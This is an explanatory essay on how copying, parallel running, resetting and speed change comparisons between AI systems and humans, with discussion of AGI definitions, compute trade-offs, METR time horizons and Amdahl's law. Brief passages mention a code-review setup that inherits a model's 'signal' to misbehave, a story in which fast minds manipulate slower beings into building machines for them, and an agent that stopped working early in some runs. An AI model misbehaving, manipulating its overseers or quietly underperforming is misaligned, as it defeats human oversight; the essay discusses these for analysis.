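# Copying, Parallel Running and Speed: Where Comparisons Between AI and Humans Hold and Fail

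## What does copying change in a comparison with humans?

A software firm with too much work for its one engineer can hire a second engineer or start a second session of an AI model it already uses. The new engineer is a different person with a different education, so she may notice mistakes that her colleague has missed for years. She takes weeks to find and months to become fully useful, and when she leaves she takes what she has learned with her. The new session starts within seconds from the same stored file as the first, so it has the same skills and weaknesses. It has no record of the first session's work unless somebody supplies one, and when the firm closes it, only what someone saved remains.

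People who write about AI constantly reason from humans to AI systems. They treat AI systems as workers when they forecast wages, as staff when they design supervision, and as a rival nation when they discuss conflict. Often they have little else to go on, because very capable AI is new. But engineers can copy an AI system, run the copies in parallel, merge its memories with another system's, restore it to an earlier state and speed up its thinking many times over, although they can do some of this only in part. Nobody can do any of it to a person. Whether a comparison with humans still holds despite these differences depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

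Such comparisons also affect policy. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI, grouped by what AI is (a brain, an alien, ordinary software), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (as a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (advice, weapons, replacing labour) and what side effects it has (pollution, catastrophic risk). Maas notes that international lawyers have likened autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals in war, with very different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. But metaphors have limited influence. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order measures. People who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures, though most of them still favoured law and order.

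One risk Maas lists is that an analogy can miss a key trait of the technology, and copying is easy to miss. His atlas comes closest to it with the frame of AI as information technology, which draws attention to increasing returns to scale. The frames that liken AI to a mind, an agent or a substitute for labour draw attention to consciousness, incentives and retraining instead. Maas wants policymakers to ask which features a metaphor hides and what follows from hiding them, rather than look for the one correct metaphor. This is good advice, but it does not explain how to tell whether a hidden feature matters. Philosophers of science have been more exact on that point.

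### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy starts from a known case and a new case that share certain features, and infers that the new case also has some further feature of the known one, or something like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from Thomas Reid, writing in 1785. The other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and several have moons, so Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they support life too.

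In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set such arguments out in two columns, one for each case. Horizontal relations run across the columns and link similar features, such as Earth's moon and the moons of Mars. Vertical relations run down a column and link features of a single case, such as a cause and its effect. Reid lists many horizontal relations but doesn't explain how a moon or a turning axis would help to produce life, which is a good reason to find his argument weak. Hesse required observable similarities between the cases and causal relations within them. She also required that the new case not be known to lack anything essential to the known one. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by analogy with the flow of fluids, and in Hesse's view that analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*,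 calls Hesse's analysis "a substantial advance", though current accounts admit spatial and quantitative relations as well as causal ones.

The problem with Hesse's rule is the word "essential". A box has a third dimension and a rectangle does not, which seems an essential difference, yet mathematicians successfully reason from rectangles to boxes. In 2010, Paul Bartha proposed judging a difference by its importance to the particular argument. The arguer must first explain how the shared features are connected, in the known case, to the further feature being inferred. A difference is then a "critical disanalogy" if it removes something that this connection needs.

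Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. An analogous conjecture is that among boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. One proof for rectangles uses the rule that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The two sides have a fixed sum, and their product is the area. The third dimension is a large difference, but the same rule holds for three positive numbers. A box with sides *a*, *b* and *c* has faces of area *ab*, *bc* and *ca*. These areas have a fixed sum, and their product is (*abc*)², the square of the volume. So the volume is largest when the three faces have equal areas, which makes the box a cube.

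Counting similarities gives no such guidance, as several British court cases show. In 1932 the House of Lords held a maker of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The maker could foresee such harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. A court later extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a defective crane, although a crane is far more like a lift than a lift is like a bottle of ginger beer. The injured workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects, so the reason for liability did not apply.

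A difference between two things can even strengthen an argument that compares them. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Three and a half billion years ago Mars was probably warmer, and in that respect less like Antarctica, but it was a better candidate for life than it is now because cold hinders life.

Testing a comparison between AI and humans therefore means identifying the mechanism that produces the conclusion in the human case, then asking whether copying, numbers, merging, resetting or speed alters it. A difference that leaves the mechanism unchanged is no objection to the comparison, however striking it is. If a difference does alter the mechanism, the conclusion may become weaker, stronger or different. The test is not a formula. John Norton, another philosopher of science, argues that no general rule licenses analogies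 and that each rests on particular facts about the cases. Where people disagree about why something happens among humans, the test will not settle whether it happens among AI systems.

Copying can remove the staff shortage that limits human customer service, but each request still costs money. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, often uses a conscientious employee as the standard. In one of its cases, a user asks a software product's service assistant for help with an unrelated coding problem. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that a human representative would feel odd about spending an hour on this, but that the case seems different if a firm could scale its representatives the way it scales Claude instances. While a human representative writes code, other customers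 wait. A firm using Claude can start another instance to serve them, but it still has to pay for the computation and decide how much to spend on a single request.

Suppose the customer asks about refunds. A human representative should not invent an answer, because the customer will act on it and may lose money. The same reason applies to an AI, even if ten thousand copies of it are serving other people at that moment. Copying can, however, multiply the harm from a bad answer.

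### What a copy shares with the original

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which are set by training and determine how the model responds to text. Like any computer file, it can be copied from one machine to another without loss. Jason Clinton of Anthropic said the company loads one unchanging file on tens of thousands of identical servers, each time "from a frozen pristine copy" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

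An instance is one running use of a model, with its own conversation or task history, and a copy is another instance of the same weights. An instance need not stay on one machine, since a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). It is disputed whether the model, the instance or something else counts as one AI. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses this question in philosophy, and *How to Count AIs* discusses it in law.

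Instances of the same model differ mostly in their context, the text and other data they are given. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that two agents with identical weights can diverge because they read different files. They can also diverge by chance. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. That piece is added to the context for the next step, so one different draw can make the outputs of two instances very different.

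Suppose a task has twenty points at which the model gives one option a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent. Two copies make the same choice at any one point with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and at all twenty with probability 0.82²⁰, or about 2 percent, so they will almost certainly do the task differently. But if the favoured option at some point is a mistake, both copies will make it with probability 0.9², or 81 percent. A programmer can turn off the random draw, and two copies with the same context will then produce nearly the same output, apart from small differences caused by the hardware.

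Copies share tendencies even when their histories differ. An employee who receives a strange request decides about one person, but when many people send the same message to one model, its instances will tend to treat them alike. For this reason, Anthropic describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". It recommends imagining a thousand different people sending the message, a few with bad intentions, and choosing the best response to all of them.

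Instances can also share a saved state. As a model processes its context, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, which a program can store and use to start several instances. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes a model that writes code and then reviews it for security flaws. If the program adds the review instruction at the end of the existing text, the review draws on the same activations as the code did, including any signal in them that it is time to misbehave. If the program puts a new instruction at the beginning, the model has to reprocess all the text, and the activations change even though the weights and nearly all the text stay the same. The post also distinguishes shared memory, such as a common store of notes, from shared reward, as when training rewards two instances for their joint result on a mathematics problem.

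Engineers decide how much a copy receives from the original. *Quine* (2026) describes a system in which each agent runs as an ordinary operating system process and can start a child from the same program. The child inherits certain settings. Files on disk persist, but an agent's working memory is lost when its process ends.

Property and obligations also depend on human rules. In a simulation in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026), sixteen service providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning software took on route-planning tasks under three sets of economic rules. The copied software completed the same task in the same way under all three, but the rules determined whether a copy held an account or took on a duty. Every task succeeded, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when a copy fails and someone has to pay.

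In practice, most instances receive little information about the larger project they are working on. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* points out that instances have separate contexts and no shared memory, and that many exist only briefly, to do a subtask without being told how it fits into the project. A new employee usually knows more about the firm after a week.

### Five properties under one name

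The remark that AI "can be copied" often covers five properties at once.

| Property | What it means | Nearest human counterpart | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | A new instance has the same weights and, where engineers choose, the same context and saved state | Identical twins, who share genes but not skills or memories | Routine |
| Running in parallel | Many instances work at the same time | A team of different people | Routine, within the limits of the available chips |
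| Merging | What separate copies have learned comes back into one model or one shared memory | A meeting or a written report | Partial |
| Resetting | An instance returns to an earlier state and has no memory of what happened since | None; amnesia comes closest | Routine for the instance, partial for its surroundings |
| Running faster | An instance completes more steps of thought per hour, each depending on the last | A quick worker, by a modest factor | Partial; it varies with the task |

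Copying, parallel running and speed are separate properties, and one can be present without the others. A backup of a model's weights on a disk is a copy, but it isn't running. Ten models from ten companies can run in parallel, though none is a copy of another. A thousand instances can read a thousand documents at once, but they can't finish a chain of a thousand dependent steps a thousand times faster. That would take higher serial speed (the last row of the table).

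Parallel running is already sold commercially. Arbel and colleagues cite the makers of the model Kimi K2.5, who advertise that it can direct a "swarm" of up to 100 sub-agents. Engineers also combine parallel running with resetting. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes software agents that try several repairs to a program from the same starting point, keep the one that passes the tests and discard the rest. Each attempt needs its own files and running processes, and the usual workarounds, such as temporary folders, don't capture every change to the files. The paper proposes building this separation into the operating system. Even then, an email sent during one attempt stays sent, and the recipient remembers it although the instance does not.

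Copies can be merged only in part. Instances can pool their records today by writing to a common store of notes, but turning the separate experience of many copies into a single improved set of weights is harder. Models write text much faster than people do, but over a whole task an instance may spend much of its time waiting for a test to finish or a person to reply.

Six comparisons with human beings recur in arguments about AI, and each relies on some mechanism in human life.

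- An AI system as a worker. Another worker raises a firm's output because she brings hours and skills that the firm lacked, and she acquired those skills through years of education.
- An AI system as a supervised employee. Managers check only a sample of what their staff do, and rely for the rest on the fact that staff have wages and careers to lose.
- An AI system as a colleague with a reputation. Years of good conduct earn trust because they are evidence of character, and because a colleague with a good name wants to keep it.
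- AI systems as a population or a rival. People with common interests can act together, and their numbers give them weight in a negotiation or a war.
- An AI system as an experimental subject. Psychologists learn about people by testing them, but a subject remembers the first test when the second begins, and no one can put the same person through two conditions from an identical start.
- An AI system as a mortal being. People resist death because they fear it, and because it puts an end to everything they had planned to do.

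## What does “human-level” mean when speed, number and cost vary separately?

Several of these comparisons begin with the claim that some AI system is, or soon will be, "human-level". If we know how skilled a person is at a job, we can guess fairly well how fast they work, how much they can take on at once and what they cost. A competent translator works at roughly the pace of other competent translators, on one text at a time, for about forty hours a week, and expects a translator's wage. But nobody can infer from the quality of an AI system's translation how quickly the system works, how many texts it can translate at once or what each one costs.

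### What the definitions hold fixed

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, included cost in its definition of "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues wanted a threshold with profound social consequences, and machines that did everything well at ten times the human wage might have few such consequences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept the definition, and its combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of reaching the threshold by 2047.

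The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term without the condition on cost. Their questionnaire, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces, requires only a machine that can do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". A very expensive machine could meet their definition but not Grace's, so forecasts from the two surveys are about different events.

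Later definitions mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work. The Levels of AGI scheme, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by performance and generality. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scheme grades autonomy separately, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers a strength, but it does not grade speed, number of copies or price.

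*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores a system from 0 to 100 percent on how well it matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It builds on a theory of human abilities that, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains, places several broad abilities, including processing speed, beneath general intelligence. Speed is one of ten abilities in the definition and adds at most 10 percent to the score, so a system that thinks a thousand times as fast as an adult gets the same 10 percent for speed as one that only matches an adult's speed.

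The AI researcher Richard Ngo puts a time limit on the humans instead. He defines a *t*-AGI as a system that beats most experts at most kinds of intellectual work when each expert has time *t*. A one-second AGI would recognise objects in pictures better than people can at a glance, and a one-year AGI would beat people at nearly everything. Ngo leaves open how many copies of the AI run and for how long. He expects that a system able to do a task at all will usually need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. *What is the t-AGI framework?* describes an extension that specifies the number of humans, not AI copies. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats *n* experts who work together for time *t*.

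METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has turned a similar idea into a measurement. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is one half. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours. The horizon also doesn't measure how much work a system can get through. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or AI instances could divide them up.

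| Definition | Standard of quality | Speed | Number of instances | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, Grace | Better than human workers at every task | Open | Open | Below the cost of human workers |
| High-level machine intelligence, Müller and Bostrom | A typical human in most professions | Open | Open | Open |
| Levels of AGI | A percentile of skilled adults | Open | Open | Open |
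| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Human pace, as one ability in ten | Open | Open |
| *t*-AGI | Most experts, given time *t* | Open for the AI | Open | Open |
| Time horizon | Success on half the tasks of a given human length | Open, up to a time limit | Open | Open, up to a limit on text processed |

Time horizons have grown so quickly that METR's earlier tasks can no longer measure them reliably. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, it published results from a suite with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's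 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The human times behind these figures are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, so a tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

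For very long tasks, measuring difficulty in human time also starts to mix the length of the work with the number of people doing it. One person might need a month to build an online shop, but several people could build the checkout and the inventory pages at the same time. Cotra doubts that many tasks take a year in the way that fixing one bug takes an hour. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

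### The compute budget

The quantities that these definitions leave open are not independent of one another. Let *N* be the number of instances running, *s* the speed of each relative to a person, and *c* the computation needed for one human-equivalent hour, meaning the work that a person of the same quality does in an hour. If the operator has *C* units of computation available per hour, then

*N* × *s* × *c* ≤ *C*.

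Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator has just enough computation to run 1,000,000 instances at human pace. If *c* stays the same, the operator could instead run 100,000 instances at ten times human pace, or 20,000 at fifty times. Each arrangement yields a million human-equivalent hours of work per hour, and "human-level" describes all three equally well. But the million slow instances suit work that divides into many parts, while the 20,000 fast ones suit long sequences of steps that each depend on the one before.

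In practice *c* rises with speed. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. To produce the next token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and a single reading can serve a whole batch of requests. A larger batch therefore lowers the cost per user, but every user waits longer for the next token.

Serving each user faster can greatly reduce a machine's total output. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) gives results from tests that the industry group MLCommons published in November 2026 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet of 72 chips. With 1,536 requests at once, the machine produced 48,929 tokens per second in total, or 31.9 for each user. With five requests, the same class of machine produced 160.9 for each user but only 804 in total. Each user received text five times as fast,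 but total output fell by a factor of 61. If an hour on the machine costs the same either way, each token costs 61 times as much.

Suppose, in the illustration, that human pace is 31.9 tokens per second. A million instances then need about 650 machines. If *c* were constant, the same machines could run 200,000 instances at five times the speed. At the measured rate of five instances per machine, they can run only about 3,300. These figures come from two ends of a curve, and a smaller gain in speed should reduce the number of instances much less. Hardware also matters. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, helped to develop a benchmark that compares established chips with newer designs, and its *TEAS Bench* (2026) quotes the research team as saying that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same".

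The available computation, *C*, is also hard to express as one number. People usually count arithmetic operations per second, but *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) argues that memory and communication between chips matter too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses an index that includes them and calculates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is still growing much faster than supply, so an operator who wants faster instances will often have to run fewer of them.

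### Quality depends on resources too

Quality partly depends on the other quantities, because the same weights often produce better work with more computation or better surrounding software. Before measuring a model's time horizon, METR staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the software that will run it and fix spurious failures. Suppose a model solves every puzzle in a reasoning test when engineers adapt the software to it, but only two thirds with the standard software. If people can solve all the puzzles, the model is human-level only with the adapted software.

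A single expensive success would be even harder to place on a human scale. An AI system might find a flaw that expert reviewers had missed in a proposed standard for digital signatures, after 50 hours and $100,000 worth of computation. At $2,000 an hour, it would cost far more than most cryptographers earn. The system would do better than the reviewers on quality but worse than almost any employee on hourly cost. The two totals alone don't show whether the money went on a few fast instances or many slower ones.

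Two models can also do equally good work at different prices. If one costs a tenth as much to run, the same money pays for ten times as many runs of it, yet "human-level" describes both models.

### "Human-level, so it replaces one worker"

This inference works for people because quality, hours and wages are linked. A firm that replaces a translator with an equally good one gets about the same amount of translation at about the same price.

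Suppose a translator costs $40 an hour and an AI system does equally good work. If the system costs $400 per human-equivalent hour, it replaces nobody. If it costs 40 cents, the translator's hourly wage buys a hundred hours of translation. The number of jobs at risk then depends on how much translation people want, so it would be a coincidence if the system replaced exactly one worker.

This assumes that the system can do the whole job, and current systems often can't. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can automate jobs. Its tasks mostly concern software, have clear criteria that a program can check, and resemble what a new hire could do without knowing the firm. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. Newsroom America's *METR's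 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

Data from inside AI companies show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with horizons on real work at 80 percent success. Faisal reports that the real horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long, respectively.

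The claim that an AI system replaces one worker needs evidence that the system can do every part of the job that the employer cannot give to somebody else. It must do so reliably enough that checking its work doesn't use up the savings, and at about the worker's wage for the same amount of work. If it costs much less, "one worker" may be a large underestimate.

### "Human-level, so nothing drastic follows"

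In a world that already has billions of human-level minds, one more person usually makes little difference, because she adds only one person's hours. A human-level AI system can matter much more, since it adds up to *C*/*c* human-equivalent hours every hour. That number was a million in the illustration, and being human-level does not limit it.

The inference can still hold if *c* is so high that only a few instances can run, or if the extra work soon runs into another limit, such as experiments that take months. Judging how far extra copies and speed can get around such limits requires separate evidence.

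Some evidence suggests that AI systems can change the pace of research at a large company even when they fall short of a good employee. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. That same month, no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. If the estimate is roughly right, the systems presumably had this effect because they are fast, numerous and cheap at the parts of the work they can do.

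A 1.7-fold acceleration is much smaller than the transformation that Lifland and colleagues expect. They use a different threshold for that, the "superhuman AI researcher", which they forecast for 2027. A company reaches it roughly when it would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. This compares two whole workforces, so speed, number and cost all count towards it.

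### A threshold for individual tasks

"Human-level" is still a useful term for a single task, because many tasks require a minimum level of ability, below which extra copies and speed achieve little. Cotra observes that debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to divide among several people, since each step depends on the ones before it. If a system loses track halfway through, running a thousand copies helps little unless someone can easily check the attempts and keep the one that worked. Once a system can do such a task, the remaining limits are mostly price and capacity, and engineers have been improving both quickly.

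How much the price matters depends on how often someone needs the task done. The flaw in the imagined signature standard only has to be found once, and $100,000 would be little compared with the cost of deploying a weak standard. But a help desk answers thousands of questions a day, so it couldn't use a system that charged even $1,000 per question, however good the answers were.

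## How much does faster thinking achieve?

An operator who runs a few fast instances instead of many slow ones expects speed to achieve more than extra instances would. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the best-known account of what speed might achieve. It defines a speed superintelligence as a mind that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is an emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person would. The emulation could work out whatever the person could work out in a century, but in less time.

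Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's estimates of what a sped-up emulation could do. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom also writes that, to a mind running at the lower of these speeds, a dropped teacup would seem to fall for several hours, though for a one-metre drop the figure is about 75 minutes. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his chapter, he suggests that a fast mind might partly cope with the slowness of the world by being very small or living in a virtual one.

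### More time for the same mind

The most persuasive case for speed is *That Alien Message*, a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and people realise that the changes encode a picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. In the years between pictures, physicists work out what sort of world they show, and by the third they have a workable theory of how its objects move. The senders turn out to be not very intelligent, and their computer is running our universe as a simulation. Humanity studies their psychology, talks its way onto their internet, simulates their chemistry and tricks one of them into mixing vials that assemble into tiny machines. People have half a billion years to do this because the simulation runs so fast that only three days pass for the aliens.

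Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently, so a mind with enough time could learn far more from the same data. But the people in the story have other advantages. Their average IQ is 140, one in a thousand is a potential Einstein, and almost the whole planet works on the message. Their speed-up is also about sixty billion times, far more than Bostrom's million. At that rate thinking takes almost no outside time, so they spend almost all of the three days waiting for the aliens to talk, open their post and mix the vials.

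Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the classic reason to doubt that more thinking time is enough. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. The dog lacks something closer to what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence of any one form could eventually develop the technology to create the others, but Wilks (2019) finds this conclusion odd in the case of speed. Bostrom's conclusion seems more plausible for a fast human than for a fast dog, since humans can already do AI research.

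The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave speed more credit. He wrote in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that "speed is what distinguishes intelligence", because evolution needed a trillion bird-years to discover flight and people needed only hundreds of person-years. But people used a better method rather than running evolution's search faster, so the example supports Vinge's view at least as much as Minsky's.

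Extra thinking time is worth little to a mind that runs out of useful things to do, and current models don't always use the extra time they are given. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked AI agents to work on tasks for a set period. When they asked for sixteen times as long on the same task, Claude Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times as long. GPT-6 Astra followed the requests much more closely, but in 14 of 158 reviewed runs it appeared to finish and then slept. Stopping is sensible when a task is done, and Fable did use more of the time on open-ended work. On one such task, it worked for 3.6 minutes when given 10, for 12 when given 40 and for 61 when given 150.

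### Chains of steps and waiting

Faster thinking can shorten a chain of steps in which each needs the result of the last, which adding workers can't do. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner. A fast mind can also handle work that could be divided among several people, doing the parts one after another without having to brief colleagues.

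Faster thinking shortens only part of a project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 80 thinking and writing and 20 waiting for deliveries, tests and replies. If they think and write 50 times faster, the 80 days shrink to 1.6 but the 20 days remain. The project then takes 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times faster. Even if thinking and writing took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so it can never go more than 5 times faster.

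This is an application of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made a similar point in 1967 about machines with many processors. If *w* is the share of the original time that goes on waiting and *s* is the speed-up of everything else, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*),

which approaches 1/*w* as *s* grows. Most of the gain comes early. In the example, thinking 10 times faster already speeds up the project 3.6 times, and going from 50 to 1,000 only raises the figure from 4.6 to just under 5. Cutting the waiting from 20 days to 10 would do far more, since at 50 times the project would then go 8.6 times faster than it originally did.

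The share of waiting varies enormously between kinds of work. The shares in this table are invented, but the order is realistic.

| Project | Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up with thinking 50 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | 1% | 34 times | 100 times |
| Software project | 20% | 4.6 times | 5 times |
| Clinical trial | 95% | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |

A mathematician needs little outside input except earlier results, and a program can check some proofs quickly. A software team has to wait for tests to run and for users to report problems. A clinical trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years takes at least five years, however fast the statisticians think.

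Measuring one model's time horizon takes METR at least one to two weeks. The measurement requires about a thousand runs, which should in theory finish in a day, but software breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious runs. Infinitely fast agents might save METR a day or two.

### How fast are current systems?

No single value of *s* describes today's models. They look fastest in desk work where somebody has already gathered the materials. On the audit tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), median running times were 7 to 12 minutes, against an estimated 2 to 12 hours for human auditors, which suggests a speed-up of roughly 10 to 100 times. But the estimates exclude senior review and rework, and the models' work would need both. When models corrected 45 completed workpapers, the share passing the strictest grading rose from 29 to 62 percent in the most improved set, from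 Claude Opus 5.5, so more than a third still failed.

The format of the files can matter as much as the model. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared agents with three people on 30 questions about a large collection of documents. The agents were about twice as fast as the people when they had to read PDFs, and about nine times as fast after a program had converted the documents into a more legible form. The agents were more accurate than the people in both cases.

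People are still faster than AI at some tasks. In *ClawBench* (2026), people took a median of 266 seconds on everyday online tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 took about 600 seconds. Newer models have since overtaken both. In the games in *Realtime-Bench* (2026), people acted on average every 0.87 seconds and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score when the clock kept running, but it passed only 36 percent of the benchmark's tasks on all three attempts.

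These times depend on more than how fast a model writes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measured Claude Fable 5 at about 91 tokens per second, far faster than anyone can type. Yet the firm estimated that Fable 5 would need 28.5 minutes per task on AA-Briefcase, a test based on office projects that last several weeks. Its tools ran for 3.1 of those minutes, and the model spent the rest writing about 139,000 tokens. If it wrote 50 times faster, the tools would still take 3.1 minutes, so the task would go only about 8 times faster. Anthropic offers a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 5 that *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts at roughly 2.5 times standard speed. If Fable 5 wrote 2.5 times faster, it would finish the task about 2.1 times faster.

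The result after 28.5 minutes was rarely correct. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Fable 5 met every criterion on just 3 percent of the tasks. Newer models do better, but sometimes by taking longer. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 at its highest setting needed over 36 minutes per task, about 50 percent longer than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On a test of computer use, however, OpenAI found in simulations that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes.

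A fast agent doesn't necessarily speed up the people who use it. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) gave a few robotics developers the same tasks with and without an agent. On the first of two trial days, those with the agent took at least as long on every task as those without it. The sample was tiny and the developers may have needed practice, but the result is consistent with writing code being only part of their job.

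### Can fast thinkers wait less?

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the world's pace will hold back even a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers. He writes that most skills require practice, and that for most kinds of work, practice comes only from slow, costly contact with the real world. For example, there are plenty of books about running a company, but hardly any complete records of somebody doing it.

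Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. Researchers can't tell whether a simulated task resembles the real one until they understand the real one, and a simulator can't contain the preferences of customers who haven't yet had to choose. He notes that even in programming, where automatic tests are unusually good, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that a popular benchmark's automatic graders accept. He compares the sealed-off AI to himself preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, but the plan is useless within minutes of the start.

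The opposing view is that fast thinkers would redesign their work to reduce waiting. Vinge pointed out that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than that by trying out "what if's" in their heads. He expected computers to run these simulations much faster still. Similarly, Yudkowsky's characters simulate the aliens' chemistry before asking anyone to mix a vial.

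Amdahl's law doesn't rule this out, because its limit applies only if the plan stays the same. Fast thinkers can switch to a plan that takes much more thinking but less waiting. Suppose the 20 days of waiting in the earlier example consist of ten two-day tests, each designed after the last one finished. With more careful planning, the team could run several tests at once and need only four rounds, or 8 days of waiting. Suppose also that this planning doubles the thinking, from 80 days to 160. At human speed, the project would then take 168 days instead of 100. At 50 times human speed, the thinking takes 3.2 days and the whole project 11.2. That is almost nine times faster than the original project, above the limit of five for the original plan.

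What faster thinking can achieve depends on the subject. Engineers know the equations for air flowing over a wing and can test many designs on a computer before building one, but nobody has a comparable simulation of a patient. Fast thinkers could still choose more promising drugs, so that fewer trials failed. They could also measure whether a tumour shrinks, which takes less time than measuring survival. But some drugs that shrink tumours don't lengthen lives, and doctors would have to wait for the survival data to find out which.

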